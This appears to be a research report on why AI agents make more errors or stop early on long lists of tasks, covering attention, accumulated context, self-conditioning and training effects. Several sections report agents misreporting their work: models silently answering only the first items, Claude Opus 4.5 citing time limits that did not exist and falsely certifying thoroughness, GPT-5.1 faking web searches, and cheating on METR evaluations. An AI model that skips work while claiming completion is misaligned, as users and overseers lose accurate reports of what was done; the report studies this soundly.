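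On its own, the attention measurement was also poor at detecting highly repetitive outputs. Its AUROC was 0.31, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value below 0.5 means that repetitive outputs tended to come with more attention to the prompt, whereas the index is based on the assumption that they come with less.

In a separate test, evidence at the front of the prompt received 5 to 10 times as much attention as evidence in the middle or at the end. So not every model favours both the start and the end over the middle, and one that mainly favours the start could neglect late items in a long prompt.

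### What should happen when an agent opens one file at a time?

If uneven attention causes mistakes, they should depend on where an item is in the visible text when the model makes its decision. Suppose an agent has to check 50 files of 1,000 tokens each. We can compare three ways of working:

- **The prompt contains all the files.** File 25 has 24,000 tokens of other files before it and 25,000 after it. With a U-shaped preference, the files around it should do worst, and file 50 should do nearly as well as file 1 or better.
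- **The agent opens a file and records its verdict before opening the next.** The harness adds each file to the end of the context, so every file is the newest text when the agent judges it. The U should largely disappear.
- **The agent opens all the files first and then writes one report.** By the time it writes, the files are spread across the context again, so the middle ones should suffer. Reopening a middle file before writing about it should help.

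In none of these cases should a U-shaped preference make the agent do worst on the last files. A preference for the start could do so in the first and third cases, but it should matter much less in the second. The growing context could still harm late files in the second case, since the agent judges file 50 with 49,000 tokens of other files before it. But that harm would come from the accumulated text, so file 1 should suffer equally if the same amount of text came before it.

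The order of an agent's work can matter even when the position of an instruction doesn't. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions with Claude Code. In most of them, a 250-line configuration file contained a rule that the agent must begin every function it wrote or changed with a particular comment. The rule was in one of five positions, from the second line to the last. Compliance ranged from 61.8% to 67.7%, with no detectable effect of position and no sign that compliance was higher at the start and end of the file than in the middle. The test could have missed differences smaller than about 6 percentage points.

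On average, the odds that a function included the comment fell by 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote. At that rate, compliance that started at 80% would fall to about 64% by the fifteenth function. But the decline was very uneven. In runs with any omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and one of the three longer tasks had no overall downward trend.

The kinds of function also changed during a session, which explains only part of the pattern. In a task to build an analytics page, compliance fell even within one type of file (page components), from 98% for the first three functions to 14% for the sixteenth onwards.

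McMillan noticed this decline only during the analysis and leaves its cause open. The rule may have been diluted, since it takes up a smaller share of the context as the session goes on. The agent may also have copied the style of its own earlier functions, including those without the comment. The decline tracked the agent's progress through the work, while moving the rule within the file made no detectable difference.

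### Can attention explain a deliberate early stop?

Attention can act only on text in the context. When Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the billing service's 100 files, the contents of the other 59 never entered its context, so it can't have missed the defects in those files by reading them unevenly. It may have overlooked some file names in a directory listing, but that would probably leave scattered gaps or gaps in the middle of the listing. It also wouldn't explain why an agent ends a run when it knows work remains.

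In several of the clearest early stops, the agent apparently recognised that its work was incomplete. GPT-5.5 named the missing files in its report on the word-game task, and GPT-5.6 Sol confirmed its submission after 11 of 81 pages, even though the request to confirm was the newest text in its context. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which averaged about one booking in the largest tasks, probably stopped in many runs before much text had built up in its context.

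Attention could still play a part. An agent may have the unfinished items in view but attend too little to the instruction to complete them all, perhaps because more recent text competes with it. Reading the agent's output can't rule this out. Researchers could measure how much attention an open model gives that instruction just before it decides whether to stop, and compare runs that end early with runs that continue. They would then have to increase that attention and see whether the agent keeps working, since a correlation wouldn't show that low attention caused the stop.

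Changing the rule for ending a run can prevent early stops without moving anything in the prompt. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents resumed tasks from the same unfinished state, with the same prompt and tools. Under an existing stopping method, 40 of 66 runs ended too early. Under a method that requires evidence that the task is complete, none did. But only 18 of those 66 runs completed a successful recovery step, and 17 of those 18 finished the task with supporting evidence, so preventing the early stop was usually not enough to get the work done.

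## Does the text that piles up make later items worse?

By the time an agent judges its fiftieth file, its context may contain the previous 49 files and its verdicts on them, including any mistakes. The fiftieth verdict could be worse because of the amount of text, the number of items already processed, or the quality of the agent's earlier output. In an ordinary run all three change together, so researchers have to hold some of them fixed to measure the effect of the others.

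Accumulated text can't explain every shortcut, because some agents, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash in the largest booking tasks, probably often stopped before much text had built up.

### Compounding without decline

Long runs fail more often than short ones even if the agent never gets worse. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 50 steps without an error in about 36% of runs (0.98⁵⁰), even though its fiftieth step is as likely to be right as its first.

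Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to work out how long a run a given accuracy allows. If p is the chance of getting a step right, the share of flawless runs falls to s after about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. Half of all runs are still flawless after about 34 steps if p is 98%, after 69 if it is 99%, and after 693 if it is 99.9%.

Decline means that p falls during the run. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the error rate in long chains of reasoning as rising linearly, by about 0.1 percentage points per step. If the rate started at 2%, it would reach 7% at step 50, and about 10% of 50-step runs would be flawless. But a constant error rate of 4.5% would produce about the same result, so we can't tell from the share of flawless runs whether the agent got worse.

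Someone with fifty unrelated files has a reason to recheck the last ten before the first ten if the agent's accuracy declines along the list, but not if errors only compound. Compounding makes it more likely that at least one verdict is wrong, without making later verdicts less reliable than earlier ones.

### More text around the same task

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a report from the AI search company Chroma, tested 18 models on simple tasks while varying the amount of text. In one test, the models had to search a collection of essays or papers for a sentence that answered a question. They did worse as the collection grew, and the decline was steeper when the sentence was less similar to the question. Moving the sentence among 11 positions in the text made no notable difference.

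In another test, the models answered 306 questions about a user's past chats. They received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did better with the short version. When models could reason first, their scores rose on both versions, but they still did better with the short one. The gap was widest for the Claude models, mainly because they declined to answer when they were unsure. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the history didn't give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it did.

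An item's position did matter when models had to copy a long text. The text repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with a single odd word somewhere in it, such as "apples" among thousands of "apple". Models were most likely to put the odd word in the right place when it came near the beginning, especially in long texts. Compounding errors could explain this, though. If a model drops one "apple" early on, everything after it is in the wrong place, however carefully the model copies the rest.

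In one 5,000-word copying run, Qwen3-8B started writing that it needed a break and might go to the beach. Other models also drifted into text unrelated to the task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced strings of syllables and part of a web address, so Qwen3-8B's remarks should not be read as fatigue.

Researchers disagree about whether length by itself does any harm. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tries to isolate the effect of length. The researchers put filler between the evidence and the question and masked it, so that the model couldn't attend to it but still processed the question as if it came thousands of tokens later. With 30,000 masked tokens, the performance of both models tested fell by at least 7.9%.

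Liu argues that the masking caused the damage, because it leaves a long gap in the position numbers, and models aren't trained on such gaps. In Liu's test, a small model's accuracy at retrieving a code fell by 46 percentage points when 32,000 tokens of filler were masked, but did not fall when the same filler was visible.

That answers the objection for retrieval, but less clearly for other tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, a small model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. Liu didn't test longer neutral text on the exam, so it might still do harm.

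### Agents with more to read

In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) varied how much information agents had to read. They took 15 office-style tasks, such as compiling an exam timetable from course pages and emails, and generated versions with 8,000 to 256,000 tokens of information, keeping the instructions the same. Each model attempted 75 tasks at every size, and a run passed only if the final result was entirely correct.

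For comparison, the last column of the table gives the calculated pass rate for an agent with a constant 94% chance of handling each 8,000 tokens of information without an error.

| Information to read (tokens) | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Constant 94% per 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 96.0% | 72.0% | 94% |
| 16,000 | 84.0% | 70.7% | 88% |
| 32,000 | 84.0% | 60.0% | 78% |
| 64,000 | 65.3% | 52.0% | 61% |
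| 96,000 | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48% |
| 128,000 | 34.0% | 38.7% | 37% |
| 256,000 | 14.7% | 21.3% | 14% |

Claude's results are within about 6 points of the calculation at every size, so compounding alone could produce a fall from 96.0% to 14.7%. At the largest size, the text Claude had to read also exceeded its 200,000-token window. GPT-5.2 started lower and fell more slowly, which suggests that many of its failures had little to do with size.

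The run records are better evidence that the agents' behavior changed. The number of tool calls grew with the amount of information up to 96,000 tokens and then mostly levelled off, so agents looked at a shrinking share of the information. In one run, an agent had to find every product that met certain criteria in a shop with more than 200 products. It fetched the first 100, found no match and ended the task.

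Zeng and colleagues describe models as becoming "impatient" as context accumulates, and attribute the agent's behavior in this run to the length of the tool output. But larger versions of a LOCA-bench task contain more records as well as more text, so the benchmark can't show whether the agent was reacting to the length of the output or the number of products.

Tests with less text in the context don't settle the question either. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 38.7% to 49.3% when it could write programs that called the tools and returned only the final result. These programs keep text out of the context, but they also process the records, so the model has fewer items to handle itself.

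Deleting old tool results is a cleaner test because the model still has to process the same records. It raised success by one or two runs out of 75, or less than 3 percentage points, for each of three models. However, for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, the harness deleted results only after the context passed 200,000 tokens. Their average run without deletion was shorter than that, so the harness probably deleted nothing in many of their runs.

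### Two thousand easy items

Chen and colleagues designed their study of multi-instance processing to separate the number of items from the amount of text. They chose eight jobs that are easy one item at a time:

- solving an arithmetic problem
- classifying a news story
- identifying a language
- counting the people named in a text
- telling odd numbers from even ones
- judging whether a text is positive or negative
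- counting a particular word
- deciding which sense of "apple" a text uses

Sixteen models first did each task on single items, and the researchers kept only the items that every model got right. They combined these items into lists of 2 to 2,000 (up to 200 for the longer news stories) and asked for a total, such as the number of positive reviews. Only an exact total counted as a success.

Every model was noticeably less reliable by the time lists passed 200 items. None succeeded more than 40% of the time with 1,000 items, and all were below 20% with 2,000. Averaged over all list lengths, success ranged from 37.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 81.8% for GPT-5.

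Occasional errors that compound over a long list could also produce a collapse like this. An error on one item in every 1,000 would leave 82% of 200-item lists flawless, 37% of 1,000-item lists and 14% of 2,000-item lists. But a faulty run would then contain only one or two errors. When the researchers asked 12 of the cheaper models for an answer to each item as well as the total, runs with wrong items contained an average of 5.5 to 117 of them, depending on the model. This suggests that the models sometimes failed on many items at once, rather than making occasional errors at a constant rate.

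Success was more closely related to the number of items than to the length of the prompt. Its rank correlation was −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with prompt length, where −1 would mean that success always fell as either one increased. These figures are hard to compare because more items always bring more text. When the researchers compared only lists with the same number of items, the correlation with length was close to zero.

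They also lengthened the items without adding any work, by attaching a block of simple sentences about green grass and blue sky to each one and labelling it as irrelevant. This raised the average length from 136 to 326 tokens, but success rates hardly changed. The result agrees with Liu's finding that neutral filler does little harm, but both tests used text that a model can easily ignore. An agent working on its fiftieth invoice would have forty-nine similar ones in its context, which may be harder to ignore.

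The output limit could also make the number of items seem more important than it is. Models could write at most 20,000 tokens, or ten per item in a list of 2,000. Each extra item leaves less room for the others, while filler in the prompt doesn't count toward the limit. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single response with at least 80% accuracy, so it can handle a long list of easy steps, though the tasks differ. A run with a higher limit would show how much of the collapse came from lack of room.

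### Answering only the first items

In 171 of 4,620 runs, the models answered only the first items in the list. Nearly all of these runs had at least 500 items. This happened in roughly 13% of the approximately 1,260 runs that were that long.

Only 27 of the 171 responses suggested splitting the list into batches. GPT-5 Nano acknowledged the difficulty in 19 of its 28 cases. Three other models did so in fewer than a fifth of theirs, and the rest never did. A user would have to count the answers to notice that some were missing.

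In these runs, an item's place in the list determined whether it got an answer. Yet Chen and colleagues found that shuffling the items made little difference to success rates and concluded that order has little effect on overall performance. Both findings can be true. Suppose a model always ignores the last 50 of 500 items. Shuffling changes which 50 it ignores, but the total is probably wrong either way, so the success rate stays the same.

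A shuffle test can therefore show that no particular order is unusually hard, but it can't rule out that accuracy is lower on late items. To test that, the researchers would have to compare accuracy by position, and they already have the answers to individual items they would need.

### Many similar entries

The number of items also matters when a model has to remember one of several similar entries. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older memories get in the way of newer ones. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested models for a similar effect. They gave the models streams of updates, like a patient's successive blood-pressure readings, and asked for the latest value of each variable. They used 46 variables and updated each one between 3 and 400 times.

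Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates, so it dropped about as much from 10 to 100 updates as it would from 100 to 1,000. In most errors, the model gave an older value of the same variable. Accuracy also fell when the researchers kept the total length of the text constant, so the older values reduced accuracy beyond the effect of a longer prompt. Telling the models to ignore them helped only slightly.

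This kind of interference should matter little when an agent judges the file it has just opened. It could matter more if the agent writes its report at the end and has to recall which invoice each of fifty similar amounts came from.

### Mistakes in the model's own history

A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a record full of errors may contain more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning.

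To test for it, they needed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model only had to carry out these steps, because the dictionary contained all the knowledge it needed and each word determined which number to add.

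All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would also produce that result, so the researchers scored each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the run went on, so earlier mistakes carried forward don't fully explain the decline.

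The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied only the share that were wrong. They measured accuracy at turn 100 in every case, so the number of turns stayed the same.

Even when the history contained no errors, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1. This part of the decline must come from the amount of text or the number of turns, which the experiment doesn't separate. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse as the researchers added errors.

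Reasoning removed the effect. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible causes:

- Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right answer instead of continuing the text in the likeliest way.
- The harness removed earlier reasoning from the context, and the models didn't refer back to their previous answers in their new reasoning.

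How a model learned to reason may matter, because older models that the researchers prompted to work step by step still showed the effect. Most current agents are trained to reason, so they may be much less prone to self-conditioning than this experiment suggests.

Keeping only the most recent turns in the context also helped the models without reasoning. This could have worked by removing errors or by shortening the text. *LEAD* (2026) uses long puzzles and algorithms to compare shortening the context with giving the model each step in isolation. Reliable performance came mainly from isolation, which suggests that shortening the text isn't enough on its own.

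### Do real agents repeat their mistakes?

Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases in GAIA (research questions), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These estimates are loose because an agent that repeats a mistake may be copying its own record, or it may instead have misunderstood the task from the start.

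Other experiments have changed the record directly. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models were more likely to repeat a failed tool call when the call and its error message stayed in the context. The effect was about 28 times as large when the same call had failed twice.

But experiments of this kind may exaggerate the problem. Sinha and colleagues inserted artificial errors, so their results may not carry over exactly to errors that a model makes by itself. In *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), a record of a move that the model would not otherwise have chosen made it more likely to play that move. When the model already favoured the failed move, it was less likely to repeat it if the record was kept than if the attempt was deleted, though it still repeated many of these moves.

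A record of mistakes may even help if it also shows how the agent corrected them. According to *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. The agents may have learned from the earlier correction, or some types of error may be easy to correct every time.

An earlier answer can influence later ones even when it isn't a mistake. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong put either "Yes" or "No" in the model's first turn and measured how its answer to the second question changed. The two versions of the conversation differed by a single token, so any change must have come from the model's apparent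 first answer.

The first answer shifted the second in all 22 models, and removing one direction from the model's internal vectors left at most 17% of the shift. A first "Yes" sometimes made a second "Yes" less likely rather than more likely. Reasoning was off in these tests, and both questions were about the same subject, so the effect might be weaker between unrelated files. But Xie and Alanwar found that verdicts on unrelated items in a batch also affect each other.

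### Inheriting an old mistake

An agent can also make mistakes late in a job by relying on its earlier ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of a data analysis in which the agent leaves out a filter. Later steps reuse the faulty table, and their results can be consistent with each other and still wrong. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long data analyses, errors specific to long tasks accounted for 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi K2.6's. The most common of these errors were wrong intermediate results that spread to later turns.

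The agent may be just as careful in turn 40 as in turn 4 and still get the wrong answer. Its work on one file doesn't usually depend on its results for unrelated files, but its work on all of them can depend on something it wrote at the start. If it turns the user's instructions into a checklist and leaves out one requirement, it will miss that requirement in early and late files alike, unless it rewrites the checklist partway through, for instance during compaction.

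### A ledger of 400 records

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) comes closest to testing a long list of separate items. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, received 400 records one at a time, and its answers stayed in the context. For each record, it had to write the number of records so far, copy a code in capitals, add two numbers and copy another short string. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead.

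Serval scored the parts of each answer separately over 20 runs:

- **Work on the current record.** The model got the code or the sum wrong in about 0.4% to 0.5% of steps throughout the run. The error rate after step 200 was 1.3 times the rate before it, but the uncertainty ranged from a slight fall to more than a doubling.
- **Recognising duplicates.** The chance of a first error rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The model didn't get worse at spotting codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier. It missed codes from much further back, and it wrongly reported new codes as duplicates 39 times after step 200, compared with once before.
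- **Counting.** The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

A repeat on another machine gave similar results, so for this model, position mattered mainly when it had to compare an item with earlier records. Errors in the history don't seem to explain the rise either. In Serval's analysis of steps with no earlier error of any kind, the model still recognised duplicates less reliably after step 200, though this comparison was based on five late errors per machine.

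In a follow-up, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a message before each record gave the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps.

Serval did not repeat the original experiment with different shares of errors in the history. The altered count is a case of inheritance because the model added one to its previous number, as the task asked, but that number was wrong.

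Adding irrelevant text before each record also disrupted the count in all 20 runs on both machines, but it did not clearly increase errors on the records themselves. A real agent in the same position might check each file as carefully as before but lose track of how many it had done, which could lead it to skip some or stop early.

The records in this test were very short and the work on each was trivial. Serval tested an 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning switched off, so a current agent with fifty difficult files might behave differently.

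## Have models learned to stop after a certain amount of work?

Some agents quit before much text has built up, and others list the missing work in their final report. Uneven attention and accumulated text don't explain these cases well. Training may also have taught models to stop after a certain amount of work, or when a limit seems close.

### How a run ends

A language model writes one token at a time, giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including one that ends the response. In an agent, a response without a tool call usually ends the run, so the stopping hazard at item k is the chance that the model writes a closing message there instead of another tool call.

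Training shapes this chance in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. If it took only length into account and imitated the examples perfectly, its chance of stopping at length t would be

h(t) = (examples that end at length t) / (examples that reach length t).

If no training example is longer than 2,000 words, a model that decides when to stop from length alone will always stop by word 2,000. Real models also respond to content, and few examples end with forty entries of a list still missing, so in practice models should sometimes write past that limit to finish a list.

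In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. If runs that stop early score well, the model will stop early more often, whatever the reason for the high scores.

### Short examples

In 2024, models typically wrote no more than about 2,000 words in one response. *LongWriter* (2024) traced this limit to the fine-tuning examples. The researchers fine-tuned GLM-4-9B, a small open model, on three sets of examples that excluded responses longer than 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words. The longest responses from the resulting models were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively. A follow-up, *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024), reports that about 0.1% of responses in chat fine-tuning data are longer than 2,000 words.

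A limit of this kind would cut off a list after a certain number of words, not items. A limit of 1,800 words would allow 36 items at 50 words each, or 72 items at 25 words each. A model could also fit in the whole list by writing less about each item.

This limit no longer applies. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's current large-context models can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response. An agent also spreads its work over many responses, so a limit on each one need not end the run. But if a model learns from examples of whole runs, and those runs are short, it could learn a similar limit on the length of a run.

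### Short training runs

Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, found such an effect in web agents. The agents could click, type, scroll, go back, search, or stop with an answer. The researchers trained an agent with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 actions per task, then tested it with a much higher limit.

Training used only successful runs, so an agent trained with a limit of five actions never learned from a success that took longer. In the test, this agent often stopped too early even though it had plenty of actions left. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for length, so a low limit was enough to cause the early stopping.

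The agent's success rate also fell as training went on, but early stopping may not be the only reason. The researchers point out that a low limit produces fewer successful runs, and so less training data.

A high limit caused other problems. The agent with a limit of 20 learned slowly and at first treated going back or trying random links as promising. Shen and colleagues got better results by raising the limit from 10 to 30 during training. The table shows the results for a 12-billion-parameter model on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites.

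| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 55.8% |
| Limit of 10 actions | 59.1% |
| Limit of 30 actions | 45.2% |
| Limit rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% |

The agent's runs shortened throughout training with the fixed limit of 10. With the rising limit, they shortened at first and then lengthened as the limit rose. This is good evidence that agents learn their typical run length from training. But most tasks in the earlier tests needed only about six actions, and developers presumably train current agents on much longer tasks.

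Agents can also stop too soon without this kind of training. When an untrained version declared a task complete, the researchers asked it to think again. It changed its action about a quarter of the time, and its success rate rose from 23% to at least 28%. In one case, it had found the address it was supposed to change but hadn't changed it. (With only 62 test tasks, 5 points is about three tasks.)

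### Penalties for long runs

Long runs cost money, so a developer might subtract points for length during training. Suppose an agent scores 1 for finishing a list correctly and loses 0.002 for every item it handles. With 16 items and a 90% chance of success, attempting the whole list has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.032, or about 0.87. With 100 items and a 15% chance of success, the expected score is 0.15 − 0.2, or −0.05. Giving up immediately scores 0, so the agent would learn to finish short lists and abandon long ones at the start.

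This resembles Gemini 3.8 Flash's results in SkillHorizon, where it completed most of the bookings in small tasks but only about one booking in the largest. A learned tendency to give up on jobs that look too big fits those results better than a fixed stopping point does, but nobody has shown that Gemini's training contained such a penalty.

The limit on a training run can have a similar effect. If a run that reaches the limit scores zero and an incomplete result sometimes scores more, the agent learns to submit before reaching the limit. In the word-game task, GPT-5.5 reasoned that an incomplete submission might be better than none. That would make sense under those rules, but less so when it still had about 160 steps left.

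The Redwood Research essay suggests that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 stop early either because of a length penalty or because they were trained in a harness that handled compaction badly, so that long runs failed. Both explanations are guesses based on the models' behaviour, not on records of their training.

Penalising length doesn't always hurt performance on late items. In the tests with several maths problems per prompt, a small model trained to keep its reasoning short did far better on sets of nine problems than a model of the same size without that training.

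### Rewards for looking finished

Now suppose the grader reads only the final report and the first ten items. With the same penalty, an agent that handles all 100 items scores 0.8, while one that handles ten and claims to have finished scores 0.98. Without the penalty, both score 1, so training doesn't reward the agent for doing the other ninety.

The Redwood Research essay argues that something like this has happened. Its author suspects that training on tasks that are hard to grade rewarded models for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail, and for not mentioning it. Several observations fit this:

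- The skipped parts were usually harder, and a program couldn't easily check them.
- When a reviewing agent pointed out missing work, Opus 4.5 often cited time constraints that didn't exist.
- One version of the harness let the agent exit only after it wrote a sentence certifying that the work was thorough. The agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it wasn't true.

When the user asked whether the model had followed all the instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't. It may already have had this information when it stopped, or the question may have prompted it to compare its work with the instructions for the first time. The essay leaves open how available the information was earlier.

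According to an OpenAI passage quoted by a forum user, Jayjader, a training bug rewarded superficial use of web tools, so GPT-5.1 learned to use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. This accounted for most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release. The case shows that a faulty reward can train a model to imitate work it hasn't done, although here the model faked searches rather than neglecting late items.

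OpenAI also found that, as reinforcement learning went on, o3 and its newer models reasoned more about how tasks are graded, rewarded or overseen. This reasoning could help a model work out how little effort would be accepted, but it could equally make the model more careful, so the increase alone doesn't explain early stopping.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that its results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. According to the technology news site eWeek (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR doesn't consider its test reliable at the higher figure. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication.

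A developer's grader that missed the same cheating during training would reward the model for it. But METR's result doesn't show whether OpenAI's graders missed it. A cheating agent may also do as much work as an honest one.

### Bad rewards or bad generalisation?

Researchers distinguish two ways training can produce unwanted behaviour. In specification gaming, the reward is faulty, and the model learns what earns a high score instead of what the designer wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the model learns something simpler that happened to work in training and fails elsewhere.

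GPT-5.1's fake searches are specification gaming, since the bug rewarded them directly. The web agent with a limit of five actions is closer to goal misgeneralisation. Stopping within five actions really was right in every run it learned from, and became a mistake only on longer tasks. ("Goal" may be too strong a word for what could be a simple habit.)

For late-list shortcuts, the two explanations make different predictions:

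- If agents are gaming a faulty grader, they should cut corners mostly where a check is difficult, and they should tend to hide it.
- If agents are carrying over a habit from short jobs, they should stop early on any job that is much longer than those in training, even when a program checks every item. They would have no particular reason to hide it.

The evidence is mixed. The Redwood Research observations and the false claims of full coverage in OverclaimBench look more like specification gaming. In SkillHorizon, a program could check every goal and agents stopped early far more often in large tasks, which suggests a habit from shorter jobs instead. But an agent that learned to cut corners under a weak grader might also do so under a strict one, especially if it can't tell which grader it has.

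The distinction matters for training because better grading should reduce specification gaming, while longer training tasks should reduce the habit of stopping after a short task's worth of work. The Redwood Research essay expresses uncertainty about how much of the problem would remain even if developers perfected the grading of their current training tasks.

### Mistaking how much room is left

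An agent may also stop because it underestimates how much more it can do. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (September 2025) that Anthropic's model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it apparently judged that its context was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Developers call this behaviour "context anxiety", although the term needn't imply any feeling.

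Cognition switched on a version of the model with a one-million-token window but capped the context at 200,000 tokens. The model then worked normally, without the shortcuts.

The model could accumulate the same amount of text in both versions. Unless the versions differed in some other way, the only change was how much room the model seemed to have. If accumulated text had caused the shortcuts, they should have continued. But Cognition describes what its developers noticed and gives no rates, so we can't tell how common the shortcuts were or whether any remained.

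Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* announced at Sonnet 4.5's launch that the model could track its available tokens. Anthropic says the software that serves the model inserts the size of the context window at the start, then a count of used and remaining tokens after each tool call. With that count in its context, the model shouldn't have needed to guess how many tokens it had left, and Cognition doesn't explain why its estimates were wrong.

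In a post on long-running applications, Anthropic reports that its engineers had the same problem with Sonnet 4.5. Compaction wasn't enough to keep the model working on long tasks, so they had to clear the whole context and start a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. The problem largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, which could work through the whole job in a single session.

That conflicts with the Redwood Research essay, which describes Opus 4.5 often finishing just before it ran out of context. The settings may explain the difference. Anthropic's engineers used automatic compaction and a separate agent that tested the finished application, whereas the essay concerns difficult tasks whose results are hard to check.

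The essay also roughly compares two window sizes. Opus 4.5 had a window of 200,000 tokens and tended to stop near the end of it, while Opus 4.6 had a window of one million and tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000. If the models stopped after a fixed amount of work, both would have stopped at about the same point, and if they reacted only to the end of the window, Opus 4.6 would have continued for longer. The tendency may depend on both the amount of work and the space left in the window, or Anthropic may have trained the two models differently.

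Neither Opus model received the automatic token counts, which Anthropic says are available only to Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. So unless the harness supplied a count, the Opus models must have responded to something else, such as the amount of text they had already processed or work they had already done.

Anthropic warns in its guide to the Claude 4 models that Claude may wrap up work as it approaches the context limit. Its *Prompting best practices* includes finishing long tasks among the differences between Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, and its *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* lists task completion among the behaviours developers may need to adjust for. This advice shows that the issue persisted after Sonnet 4.5, but we can't tell from it how often current models stop early or whether a mistaken estimate is the cause.

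### Giving up on puzzles

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure context anxiety with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 12 disks need 4,095. The researchers gave six models 270 puzzles and had other models look for statements that the task was too long to complete.

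The share of failures in which the model gave up for this reason ranged from 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 73.4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was only 10.7% for Sonnet 4.5, the model that made context anxiety well known among developers. Perhaps a single puzzle doesn't produce the same behaviour as a long session of tool calls.

Models that expressed this concern overestimated the tokens their solution had needed by about 24%, while the others underestimated by about 19%. The researchers conclude that overestimation leads models to give up. But they asked for the estimate after the model had finished, and a model that has just called a task too long may give a high estimate to be consistent with that.

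Accuracy was also 15.3 percentage points lower when the model expressed concern, controlling for the model and the number of disks. This too is a correlation, and a model that is doing badly may write more and then mention the limit. Failed runs that mentioned the limit did use more tokens than other failed runs, so many of these models didn't quit at the start.

Giving up on the largest puzzles may be sensible, even if the model has enough room to write the answer. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete 4,095 moves without an error in only 1.7% of attempts.

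The most useful result comes from Igbinedion and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on reasoning from correct solutions that never mentioned running out of room. They trained the model on puzzles with an even number of disks and tested it on puzzles with an odd number. The rate of detected concern about running out of room fell from 0.63 to 0.34 with 7 disks and from 0.28 to 0.12 with 5 disks.

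Accuracy rose much less. Out of 30 puzzles of each size, the model solved two more with 5 disks (76.7% to 83.3%) and one more with 7 (3.3% to 6.7%). A control model, trained on correct solutions whether or not they mentioned the limit, fell to 46.7% with 5 disks. So the examples changed how readily the model gave up, but it probably couldn't have solved most of the puzzles it had abandoned.

### Leaving a large budget unused

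Agents may also stop early because they don't account for how much budget they have. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave search agents hard questions and separate allowances for searches and page visits. They then added a tracker that reported the used and remaining allowances after every tool call. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online.

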